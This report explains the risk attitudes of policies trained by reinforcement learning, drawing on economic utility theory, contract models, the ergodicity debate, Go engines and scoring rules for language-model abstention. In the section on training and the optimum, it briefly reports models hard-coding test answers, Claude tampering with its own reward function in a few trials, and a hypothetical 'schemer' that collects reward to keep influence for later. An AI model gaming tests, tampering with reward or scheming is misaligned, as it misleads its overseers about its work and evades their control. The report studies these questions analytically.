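# Risk attitudes of policies trained to maximize expected return

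## What a risk attitude is, and why a paid worker has one

A risk attitude is how a decision-maker values an uncertain result compared with a certain one. Economists use the idea to explain why people buy insurance, spread their savings over many investments and prefer a steady salary to a larger but uncertain income. The idea also applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, a family of trial-and-error methods, since these programs also choose among uncertain results. Such a program might hold a stock or sell it, attack in a game or wait, answer a hard question or decline to. Researchers call the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network, its *policy*. Economists developed the theory of risk to explain the choices of people who live on what they earn, and much of the theory depends on that fact.

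### The price of a coin flip

Suppose you can choose between $40 for sure and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip's *expected value*, the average of its possible amounts weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50. Many people take the $40, even though someone choosing by expected value would take the flip.

Economists describe both kinds of person by assigning each amount x a number u(x), its *utility*, and assuming that people pick the option with the highest expected utility. If u is a straight line, that is also the option with the highest expected number of dollars. If u rises more and more slowly, the step from $0 to $50 adds more utility than the step from $50 to $100, so the person would rather have a certain $50 than an even chance of $0 or $100.

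The *certainty equivalent* of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and the *risk premium* is the gamble's expected value minus that amount. Someone whose certainty equivalent for the flip is below $50 is *risk-averse*, someone at $50 is *risk-neutral*, and someone above $50 is *risk-seeking*. We have to specify the quantity these terms apply to (here, dollars), since a person can be risk-neutral about points in a game and risk-averse about money.

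In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992) tested this gamble on 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed the gamble next to seven sure amounts, then next to seven more that narrowed down where the student switched between the gamble and the sure amount. The median certainty equivalent was $36, a risk premium of $14. The same students favored risk in other gambles. Their median value was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, which is worth $5 on average. They considered an even chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $42, so they would have gambled to avoid a sure loss of $45. Human risk attitudes vary with the probabilities and with whether the gamble involves gains or losses, so a single number cannot describe them.

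### Constant absolute risk aversion

Economic models mostly use a single number anyway. The most convenient version is *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA, which has the utility function

u(x) = −exp(−ax),

where a, measured per dollar, sets the strength of the aversion. Take a = 0.01. The utility of $100 is −exp(−1), about −0.368, and the utility of $0 is −1, so the coin flip has an expected utility of about −0.684. The sure amount with that same utility is −ln(0.684)/0.01, or about $38. A person with this utility function takes the $40.

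With a = 0.005, the flip is worth about $44 to the person, so they take it over the $40. They switch to the $40 when a rises above about 0.008. Taking the $40 is therefore evidence of risk aversion, but taking the flip is weak evidence of risk neutrality, because a mildly risk-averse person takes it too.

"Constant" means that the person's risk aversion doesn't change with wealth. Giving them an extra w dollars beforehand multiplies every utility by the same factor, exp(−aw), which doesn't change how they rank the options. The flip is therefore worth $38 to them whether they are poor or rich. When the amounts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the certainty equivalent is exactly the mean minus a/2 times the variance. A coin flip isn't normally distributed, but this formula still gives $50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = $37.50, close to the true $38.

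CARA describes people poorly once the stakes change. A value of a near 0.012 reproduces the students' $36, but it also implies that an even chance of $200 is worth about $51, whereas the median student put it at $76. At a = 0.01, an even chance of winning a prize is never worth more than about $69, however large the prize. The formula is best taken as a local approximation for a limited range of stakes. This report returns to CARA later, as an attitude that some researchers propose to train into AI systems.

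### Pay by results

The standard account of risk at work starts from an employer who cannot observe effort. The employer can pay for results instead, but results depend partly on luck, so pay by results makes the worker's income a gamble. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the model in a general form, and its simplest case has one task. The worker chooses an effort e, measured by the dollars of output it brings in on average. Actual output is e plus normally distributed noise with variance s². Pay is a fixed part F plus a share b of output. Effort has a cost to the worker of (c/2)e², so each further unit costs more than the last, and c is the steepness of that rise. The worker has CARA utility, with r in place of a. The certainty equivalent of the job is then

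F + b·e − (c/2)·e² − (1/2)·r·b²·s².

The first two terms are expected pay, the third is the cost of effort, and the last is the risk premium. Under CARA, the risk premium is r/2 times the variance of pay, which is b²s² because the worker receives a share b of output with variance s².

One more dollar of expected output earns the worker b and costs c·e, so the worker raises effort until e = b/c. The employer, whom the model takes to be risk-neutral, expects to keep (1 − b)e − F. Since F only moves money from one side to the other, both do best with the share that maximizes the sum of the two amounts, e − (c/2)e² − (1/2)r b² s². Putting in e = b/c and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

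b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²).

The share is lower when the worker is more risk-averse or output is noisier. It is also lower when the cost of effort rises more steeply, because a worker who responds little to incentives gives the employer little in return for the risk. Holmström (2016) points out in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the employer ends up paying for the worker's discomfort, because the contract has to be good enough for the worker to accept.

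If r = 0.01 per dollar, c = 0.01, and the noise in a day's output has a standard deviation s of $50, the same as the coin flip's, then r·c·s² = 0.25 and the best share is 0.8.

| Share b | Expected output | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Joint surplus at r = 0.01 | Joint surplus at r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.4 | $40 | $8 | $2 | $30 | $32 |
| 0.8 | $80 | $32 | $8 | **$40** | $48 |
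| 1 | $100 | $50 | $12.50 | $37.50 | **$50** |

Raising the worker's share from 0.8 to 1 adds $20 of output, but it also costs $18 in effort and $4.50 in risk premium. The risk-averse worker and the employer are therefore jointly better off stopping at 0.8. If the noise doubles to $100, the best share falls to 0.5.

When the worker is risk-neutral (r = 0), the formula gives b = 1 regardless of the noise, and there is no longer a trade-off between insuring and motivating the worker. In the resulting arrangement, which Holmström describes, the employer in effect rents the business to the worker, who keeps all the output, pays a fixed fee, and chooses the effort that is best for the two of them together. In the example, the fee could be anything up to $50 a day. The worker would ask for no extra compensation for the risk of bad days.

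Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, showed that a linear contract, which gives the worker a constant share of output, is optimal when a CARA worker can adjust effort as results come in. In a model where the worker chooses effort only once, the employer can do better, coming arbitrarily close to the ideal with a flat wage and a rare, severe penalty for terrible results. Holmström's illustration is a salesperson with a monthly target, who pushes sales into the next month when the target is either out of reach or already met. A constant share removes the motive to delay sales, because each sale earns the same whenever it is made. The proof relies on CARA because it means past luck doesn't change the worker's attitude to the next gamble, so the best share stays the same throughout the month.

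But strong incentives can be wrong for a job even when the worker is risk neutral (r = 0) and needs no insurance, because part of the work may be impossible to measure. In their 1991 paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure but whose care the homeowner cannot. Any bonus for punctuality makes the contractor focus entirely on being punctual. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract is a fixed wage, "even if the contractor is risk neutral". This result assumes that contractors do some work willingly without a bonus.

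### Why wages make people cautious

The model takes r as given. The usual explanation for a positive r is that people spend their wages. The first dollars of income go to rent and food, and later ones to things that matter less, so losing some income in a bad month hurts more than gaining the same amount in a good month helps.

This explanation implies that the same gamble should trouble a poor person more than a rich one. Logarithmic utility, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, is a simple way to quantify this. A person with $100 to live on would value the coin flip at about $41. Someone with $10,000 would value it at $49.88 and so be practically risk-neutral.

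Diminishing need cannot fully explain people's caution, however. Logarithmic utility yields the students' median of $36 only for someone whose entire wealth is about $46. Tversky and Kahneman found only slight curvature in how their subjects valued gains. Much of the caution in their fitted model comes from how it weights probabilities. An even chance of winning counts for about 0.42 instead of 0.5, which by itself lowers the value of the flip to $42. So people who live on their wages have a good reason to dislike large swings in income, but part of the human dislike of small gambles comes from habits of judgment that have little to do with need.

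### What a reward is to a policy

Reinforcement learning has something like a wage. A policy takes in a situation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. After a step, or at the end of an answer, the training program computes a number called the *reward* from some *outcome quantity*, such as money earned, points scored or questions answered correctly. The sum of the rewards over one episode (one game, say, or one problem) is the *return*. Training runs many episodes and adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions that led to higher returns become more probable. The usual aim is to maximize expected return, and variance does not count in that objective, as the next section shows.

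Training by reward resembles pay by results, which has drawn people to the economics of contracts. *Governing AI Agents*, a 2025 work of legal scholarship, treats getting AI systems to pursue what their users want as a principal-agent problem, in which the agent's behavior departs from the principal's goals. That problem does carry over to AI, but the wage model also requires a worker who wants the money for what it buys.

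A policy does not spend its reward. It has no rent to pay after a run of zeros, and a high return in one episode does not make the next one less urgent. The reward is used only to update the network. In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in stronger terms that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and that it is a mistake to treat it as the trained system's utility function. Turner also predicted that such systems would not come to value the reward signal for its own sake, but has since become less confident of this, partly because language models already have the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins.

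That dispute matters less for risk attitudes than it might seem. Even if a policy did pursue reward as a goal, it could want more reward without valuing each further point less than the one before. A worker buys insurance because each extra dollar matters less to them than the last. We would still have to find out whether the value the policy places on each further point changes as its reward grows, and why.

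When a company sells an AI agent's services, someone consumes the money. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) models such agents as maximizing the user's payment minus the cost of the task, and concedes that this rests "to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers". The provider is a firm with salaries and suppliers to pay. It may well dislike a contract that makes its income depend on luck, so the wage model, with r above zero, can describe its bargaining with customers. But the firm's risk aversion affects what the policy does only if someone builds it into the training or the instructions.

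A policy that has to choose between $40 and the coin flip will still pick one, and its choices across many different amounts will reveal a certainty equivalent, just as the students' answers did. In that sense it has a risk attitude, but it earns no wage that would account for it. What sets a trained policy's attitude to risk?

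## What maximizing expected return asks of a policy

One candidate is the objective itself. Reinforcement learning scores a policy π by

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

the expected return over an episode of T steps. The average covers every way the episode could go, given the chances in the environment and the policy's own random choices. Many versions also multiply later rewards by powers of a *discount factor* γ, slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. J takes no account of how widely returns scatter around their average. A policy that earns 50 points every time has the same J as one that earns 100 or 0 on a coin flip.

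### How the update treats variance

Policy-gradient methods are a common way to raise J. In the basic rule, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes it, training reinforces each action in proportion to the return that follows it. Take a policy that makes one decision and keeps a score for each option, choosing an option with probability proportional to exp(score). After an episode with return G, the update raises the chosen option's score by η·G·(1 − p), where p is the probability that option had and η is a small step size. It lowers each other option's score by η·G times that option's own probability. Averaged over everything that could happen, an option's score changes by

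η · p · (m − J),

where m is the option's mean return. Two options with the same mean and the same probability therefore get the same expected update, however different their variances.

Suppose the training program gives one point of reward per dollar for the choice between $40 and the coin flip, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time, so that J = 45. When the policy flips and gets heads, the flip's score rises by 50η. Tails leaves the score unchanged, and choosing the $40 lowers it by 20η. The average change is 0.25 × 50η − 0.5 × 20η = 2.5η, so over many episodes the policy drifts toward always flipping. It would do the same, more slowly, if the sure amount were $49.99, and the drift would reverse at $50.01. The optimal policy's certainty equivalent for the flip is exactly $50, so the policy is risk-neutral in reward, and it is also risk-neutral in dollars only because each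 dollar earns one point.

If the sure amount is exactly $50, both options have m = J, and the expected update is zero whatever the policy's probability of flipping. Always flipping, never flipping and every mixture of the two are equally good under the objective, so the choice depends on other factors, such as the network's starting weights or chance variation in a limited sample of episodes.

Risk neutrality is hard to fault when gains simply add up. Taking the flip 100 times earns $5,000 on average, compared with $4,000 for taking the sure amount every time, and has less than a 2% chance of earning less than $4,000.

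### When gains compound

Maximizing expected return looks much worse when each result sets the stake for the next round. Suppose a gambler bets all their wealth each round on a coin flip that adds 50% on heads and takes away 40% on tails. The mean factor per round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so after 100 rounds expected wealth is about 131 times the starting amount. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median gambler, who gets 50 of each, ends with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times the starting amount. Only about 14% of gamblers finish ahead. Roughly four fifths of the mean comes from the two in 10,000 who get 68 heads or more.

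If a policy can choose what share F of its wealth to bet each round, its expected wealth grows by a factor of 1 + 0.05F per round, so maximizing expected wealth means betting everything. If the reward is instead the logarithm of wealth, the quantity to maximize is the average of log(1 + 0.5F) and log(1 − 0.4F), which is half the logarithm of 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F². This is highest at F = 0.25, the share given by the Kelly criterion.

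| Share bet each round | Mean after 100 rounds, from $100 | Median after 100 rounds, from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 |
| 0.25 | $346 | $186 |
| 0.5 | $1,181 | $100 |
| 0.75 | $3,970 | $15 |
| 1 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained policies on this game with PPO, a policy-gradient method. They ran each policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting with a wealth of 100. The policy trained on gains in wealth finished with a median wealth of 0.00025 and a mean of 115. The policy trained on changes in the logarithm of wealth finished with a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883.

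The plain policy therefore trailed even on the mean, but only because 100 runs were too few to include its rare, very large winnings. Over a million runs, its mean was about 48,010. The logarithmic policy also fell short of its own optimum, since betting exactly a quarter every round would give a median near 50,000. In both cases, the optimum describes the trained policy only approximately.

### The ergodicity debate

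A process is *ergodic* when the average across many separate runs equals the average over time along a single run, which is not true of the compounding bet. The physicist Ole Peters argues that economists have overlooked this difference, and that much of what they call risk aversion is a sensible pursuit of growth over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) translates between maximizing growth over time and maximizing expected utility. Someone maximizing long-run growth behaves like a risk-neutral person when gains add, and like a person with logarithmic utility when gains multiply.

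Economists reply that a utility function already covers the case. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, point out that expected utility ranks probability distributions over results and requires no assumptions about averages over time. They also give an example in which maximizing average growth leads to a bad choice. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A always divides wealth by 1,000 each round. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power 200,000. B has a more than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million, but A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare loss is enormous on a logarithmic scale. The example is an equally strong objection to using logarithmic utility as a universal rule.

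Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the growth rule with expected utility theory on a standard investment problem. An investor divides wealth between a safe asset and a risky one whose expected return is higher by d and whose volatility is σ. The growth rule puts a share d/σ² into the risky asset. Expected utility theory, with the utility functions most common in finance, gives d/(γσ²), where γ here measures the investor's risk aversion. The growth rule is therefore the special case γ = 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility. Toda concedes that this criticism won't persuade someone who already rejects expected utility. The paper calls Peters's approach pseudoscience on the grounds that it has produced few testable predictions beyond this case.

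The two sides disagree less about training a policy than their language suggests. Both accept that maximizing expected wealth means betting everything and that maximizing expected log wealth means betting a quarter. They differ over where the logarithm comes from. Peters derives it from the way wealth grows, and Baumann and colleagues propose an algorithm that learns a suitable transformation from data. An economist would ask who owns the money. An owner with a single account might well want the logarithm, but an owner who runs the same bet in enough separate accounts and pools the proceeds receives close to the mean, and so has a reason to prefer it. I think the economists have the better argument on the narrow question of choosing a reward, because a designer cannot tell from the growth of wealth alone which owner the policy serves.

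Some warnings about expected value are really about episode length. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot choosing between two routes. The direct route earns 90 points a trip but carries a 1% chance that someone in the crowd destroys the robot. The safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher expected reward on a single trip, about 89, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be destroyed eventually. The expected total over a series of trips already reflects that loss. It is higher for the direct route in a series of up to 22 trips, and higher for the safe route in anything longer. A risk-neutral policy would therefore protect the robot as long as its episodes were long enough to include the deliveries a destroyed robot would miss.

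### Goals that no ordinary reward expresses

Using the logarithm of wealth as the reward replaced a reckless optimal policy with a careful one. For a single choice, a designer can produce any attitude to risk by choosing the right reward. For example, if the reward for x dollars is −exp(−ax), the optimal policy has the CARA attitude. Over many steps, this approach is limited because an ordinary reward function is *Markov*, meaning that each reward depends only on the current state and action.

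Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that for any fixed discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank all possible sequences of states and actions the same way, then one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore cannot replace a Markov reward with another whose return is an exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the first one's return, the usual ways of modeling risk aversion.

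The reason is that for a Markov reward, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A risk-averse decision-maker, however, may need to know how much they already have. Under logarithmic utility, for instance, someone with $50 should take the $40, while someone with $10,000 should take the flip.

The limit doesn't apply to the compounding bet if the state includes current wealth, as Baumann and colleagues describe in their tutorial. The reward for each round is then the change in the logarithm of wealth, and these changes add up to the total growth in log wealth. The theorem covers every possible sequence of states, including ones that a particular environment never produces. Skalse and Abate accept that curved versions of the return become possible in a tree-shaped environment, where each state has only one history. They consider this a minor exception, since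 the designer must know the environment in detail and the resulting reward won't carry over to another one. Text generation is tree-shaped, though, because the text so far records every earlier step. A designer who rewards a language model once, at the end of an answer, can apply any curve to the score.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give a general answer. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories and ask when maximizing a sum of Markov rewards would reproduce them. It does so exactly when five axioms hold. Four are the standard conditions for expected utility:

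- *Completeness*: any two distributions can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: between a better and a worse option there is always some mixture exactly as good as a given option in the middle.

Under the fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a factor that depends only on that step. The value of a step t followed by a history h is then r(t) + γ(t)·u(h), where the discount γ(t) may vary from step to step.

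That freedom lets CARA back in when rewards are never negative. Write the utility of a total G as 1 − exp(−aG), which ranks gambles exactly as −exp(−aG) does. A gain of x followed by a further total of G is worth

1 − exp(−a(x + G)) = [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax) · [1 − exp(−aG)].

This has the required form, with a reward of 1 − exp(−ax) for the step and a discount of exp(−ax) on everything after it. The policy doesn't have to track past winnings, because under CARA they don't affect the next choice. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which assumes a single fixed discount.

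Penalizing variance is harder. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the policy first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the objective is the mean minus more than twice the variance, the second policy scores higher, but it has to remember the first number. Adding that number to the state solves this example, but it doesn't produce a reward whose expected value ranks every policy by the penalized mean. Under the same penalty, a coin flip between totals of 0 and 1 scores lower than a certain total of 0, whereas the expected reward of a mixture always lies between the expected rewards of its parts.

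### The optimum and the trained network

These results describe the policies that score highest. Training produces a network that earned high returns in the situations it was trained on, and many different networks could do that. If every training episode offers $40 or the coin flip, a network that picks the option with the higher average payoff takes the flip, and so does one that picks the option with the largest possible prize. Both earn the same return, so training doesn't favor either. If they are then offered $40 or a 10% chance of $100, the first network takes the $40 and the second gambles.

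Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that high reward in training doesn't show that a policy pursues reward. If a policy gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes but didn't produce animals that pursue this above all else. Turner also rejects appeals to theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, because they assume far more exploration than a real learner can do. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment.

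Others consider reward a likely goal. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), training strengthens whatever patterns in the network lead to rewarded actions. Varied training may therefore favor a network that works out what will earn reward, because it can do well on unfamiliar tasks, where a network with a separate habit for each task does poorly. The essay also describes two other kinds of network that could score just as well: one with a patchwork of narrower motives, and a *schemer*, which collects reward to keep its influence for some later purpose.

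The evidence doesn't yet settle the matter. Turner, writing as TurnTrout in a 2025 follow-up, cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead the language model Claude, step by step, to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Models do often exploit badly specified tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution, which a model might do without caring about the reward number. Redwood Research, however, sees signs of motives resembling reward-seeking in some current models. Turner acknowledges that different motives can produce identical behavior, and that a model's written reasoning may mention reward for several reasons.

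The two views make different predictions about an unfamiliar gamble. Suppose a policy earns one point per dollar in training and learns to choose by expected dollars across many kinds of gamble. Someone then convinces it that in the next episode reward will stop rising at $40. If it pursues reward, it should take the sure $40, because the flip now earns only 20 points on average. If it pursues dollars, it should still take the flip. A policy with a patchwork of habits could choose either option, depending on which training case the offer most resembles.

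A policy's attitude to risk is harder to predict after training, when it no longer receives reward. Redwood Research suggests that a reward-seeker may act as though it were still in training. Its handling of a customer's money would then depend on how it guesses a trainer would score the result. If a policy has acquired some other goal, its training doesn't determine how it treats risk in pursuing that goal. A schemer that chose actions by expected reward throughout training could be very cautious about losing its influence, or willing to stake all of it at once.

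Training may leave a policy's risk attitude undetermined even if the policy pursues reward. Many tasks pay 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With only two possible rewards, any policy that prefers 1 to 0 does best by maximizing its chance of success, whatever its risk attitude. A risk-averse reward-seeker and a risk-neutral one would therefore behave identically on every such task, and could differ only when a choice involved three or more sizes of reward.

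## How reward shape, budgets and stopping rules produce caution or gambling

Designers often use a reward other than one point per dollar. They may cap the reward, give it only above a threshold, or end the episode when the money runs out. A policy that is risk-neutral in reward can then be cautious or reckless with money, and we can usually work out which from the reward function.

### One gamble, four rewards

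Let f(x) be the reward for ending up with x dollars. A policy that maximizes expected reward compares f(40) with the average of f(0) and f(100).

| Reward | $40 for sure | Coin flip | Choice | Sure amount at which the choice switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per dollar | 40 | 50 | Flip | $50 |
| 1 point per dollar, up to 50 points | 40 | 25 | $40 | $25 |
| 1 point for at least $30 | 1 | 0.5 | $40 | $30 |
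| 1 point for at least $60 | 0 | 0.5 | Flip | $60 |

A reward function f that flattens as dollars increase makes the policy risk-averse in dollars, and one that steepens makes it risk-seeking, just as the shape of the utility function u does for a person. But a person's utility function describes what money is worth to that person, whereas a designer may cap a reward only to keep training stable.

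Under a threshold, the same policy plays safe when a safe option reaches the threshold and takes long shots when none does. With the threshold at $30, it takes a sure $40 over the flip. But it takes a 10% chance of $100 over a sure $20, even though the gamble is worth only $10 on average, because $20 earns no more reward than nothing.

Some early agents for Atari video games acquired an attitude to risk as a side effect of engineering choices. DeepMind's 2015 deep Q-network replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative one with −1, because raw scores differ enormously between games. A $1 reward then counts as much as a $100 reward, so a policy would take a sure dollar over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. In 2018 Tobias Pohlen and colleagues at DeepMind removed the clipping and compressed the agent's estimates of future return with a function close to a square root. This compression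 leaves the best policy unchanged in a game without chance. When results are random, the agent averages compressed values, and it would treat the coin flip as worth about $30.

### Games scored as won or lost

In the board game Go, the player with more points at the end wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs earned the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by fifty, so their reward had a threshold at a margin of zero. Go players noticed that the programs gave points away when ahead and often won narrowly. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) attributes this to the win-or-lose reward.

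Suppose a program that is ahead can play a quiet move that wins by 1 point for certain, or an ambitious move that wins by 21 points nine times in ten and otherwise loses by 9. The ambitious move is worth 18 points on average, but the program plays the quiet one because that move is certain to win. If the program is behind and quiet play is certain to lose by 1 point, it chooses an invasion that wins one game in 20 and loses the others by 40 points.

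*SAI* (2019) describes a test of this on the small 9×9 board. It compared Leela Zero, an open-source program built like AlphaGo Zero, with SAI, which can aim for a large margin. Two strong amateurs looked at 20 games by each program, without knowing which was which, and judged whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves. They found none in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's.

A policy can also give points away because it is indifferent to the margin, not because it is cautious. Leela Zero won all 200 games from which its sample was drawn. Nearly every sensible move wins against such a weak opponent, so the reward is almost the same whether a move keeps a lead of 20 points or 2. This indifference probably explains much of the point loss in this test.

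Rewarding the margin itself has the opposite drawback. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) points out that a small chance of a huge victory could outweigh a high chance of winning by half a point, and this would make the program weaker. For example, a player who loses by 2 points 60% of the time and wins by 10 points the other 40% has an average score of +2.8, but will probably lose. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) notes that such positions arise when a player has a slim chance of capturing a large group of stones.

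The program KataGo combines the two rewards. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it maximizes

sign(x) + c·f((x − x₀)/b),

where x is the final margin, b is the width of the board, c sets how much the score matters, and f is an S-shaped curve that levels off in both directions. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to the margin it currently expects. Small, likely gains near that margin are therefore worth pursuing, but huge and improbable ones add little. Large, improbable losses cost little too. In its score term, KataGo is thus cautious about gains above the expected margin and willing to gamble over losses below it, much like Tversky and Kahneman's students when they faced even chances.

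### When guessing is free

Many training and testing programs give a language model 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model has a chance q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better choice whenever q is above zero, whatever the model's attitude to risk. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models continue to state plausible falsehoods after post-training. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions an answer with factual errors may score higher than "I don't know".

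Benchmarks affect a model indirectly, because developers choose training methods and data partly by benchmark scores. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested the effect of a training reward that itself has this form. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition math problems, each followed by an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Every problem had an answer, so that reply never earned a point. They also tested the models on math word problems that have no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of these before training and 8% afterward. The other three models refused 1% or fewer after training.

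Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, such as ones missing a key number, and gave a point for refusing those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, although it had trained only on math problems. But its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse until 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

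Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. The reward scheme only partly supports this conclusion, because it rewarded recognizing unanswerable questions but gave nothing for refusing an answerable one, however unsure the model was. One problem in ten was unanswerable, so a policy that couldn't identify those problems should still have guessed whenever its chance of solving an answerable one was above 1 in 9. All the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the experiment doesn't show how often the retrained models refused factual questions they could have answered.

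### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t with each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores 0. Answering with a chance q of being right then earns, on average,

q − (1 − q)·t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q exceeds t. A target of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to a penalty of 3, and 0.9 to a penalty of 9.

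The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gives an equivalent rule that awards t points for abstaining and none for an error. If abstaining earns 0.4 points and the model is 50% confident in its answer, its choice is a smaller version of the one between $40 and the coin flip. A policy that maximizes expected points should answer.

Because abstaining adds a third size of reward, these questions can in principle reveal a policy's risk attitude toward reward itself. With a penalty of 1 point, a risk-neutral policy answers when it is more than 50% sure, while a policy with CARA utility over points and a = 1 answers only when it is more than 73% sure. But a risk-neutral policy that underestimates its own accuracy would also abstain too often, so we would need to know the policy's confidence before calling it risk-averse.

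The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if a correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4.

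In the journal version's run, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong when the question came without a scoring rule. When the researchers told it always to give its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, but only about 6 more correct ones. Withholding answers this inaccurate raises the expected score when the penalty for an error is more than about a tenth of the credit for a correct answer.

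The evidence is mixed on whether models adjust when the prompt states the penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score was 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the scoring and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

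*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that models barely adjusted to stated penalties. It gave 11 leading models questions from grade-school math, medicine and graduate-level science, with penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. The kind of question may explain part of the difference between the two experiments. A model can detect when it fails to recall an obscure fact, but it always has a candidate answer after working through a math problem or comparing multiple-choice options. In both experiments, the models answered too often at high penalties, which could reflect indifference to the penalty or overconfidence in their answers.

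### Training with a penalty

Several groups have put the penalty for errors into the training reward. *TruthRL* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for an error, so answering has the higher expected reward when confidence is above 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 1 and −1 but varies the reward r for "I don't know", so the break-even confidence is (1 + r)/2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that Jha, Mahajan and colleagues had trouble with exploration on open-ended tasks. In general, a policy that almost never says "I don't know" has few chances to earn the reward for saying it.

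Mohamadi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of several wrong-answer penalties λ, where the break-even confidence for answering is λ/(1 + λ). Their first task used logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, a small model (Qwen3-1.7B) answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones.

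The policy trained with a penalty of 20 declined every puzzle, which earns 0. It could have scored higher, since the policy trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.559 points per puzzle even with 20 points deducted for each error. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly ended the same way. About 80 steps into training, its policy was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it was declining only 10%.

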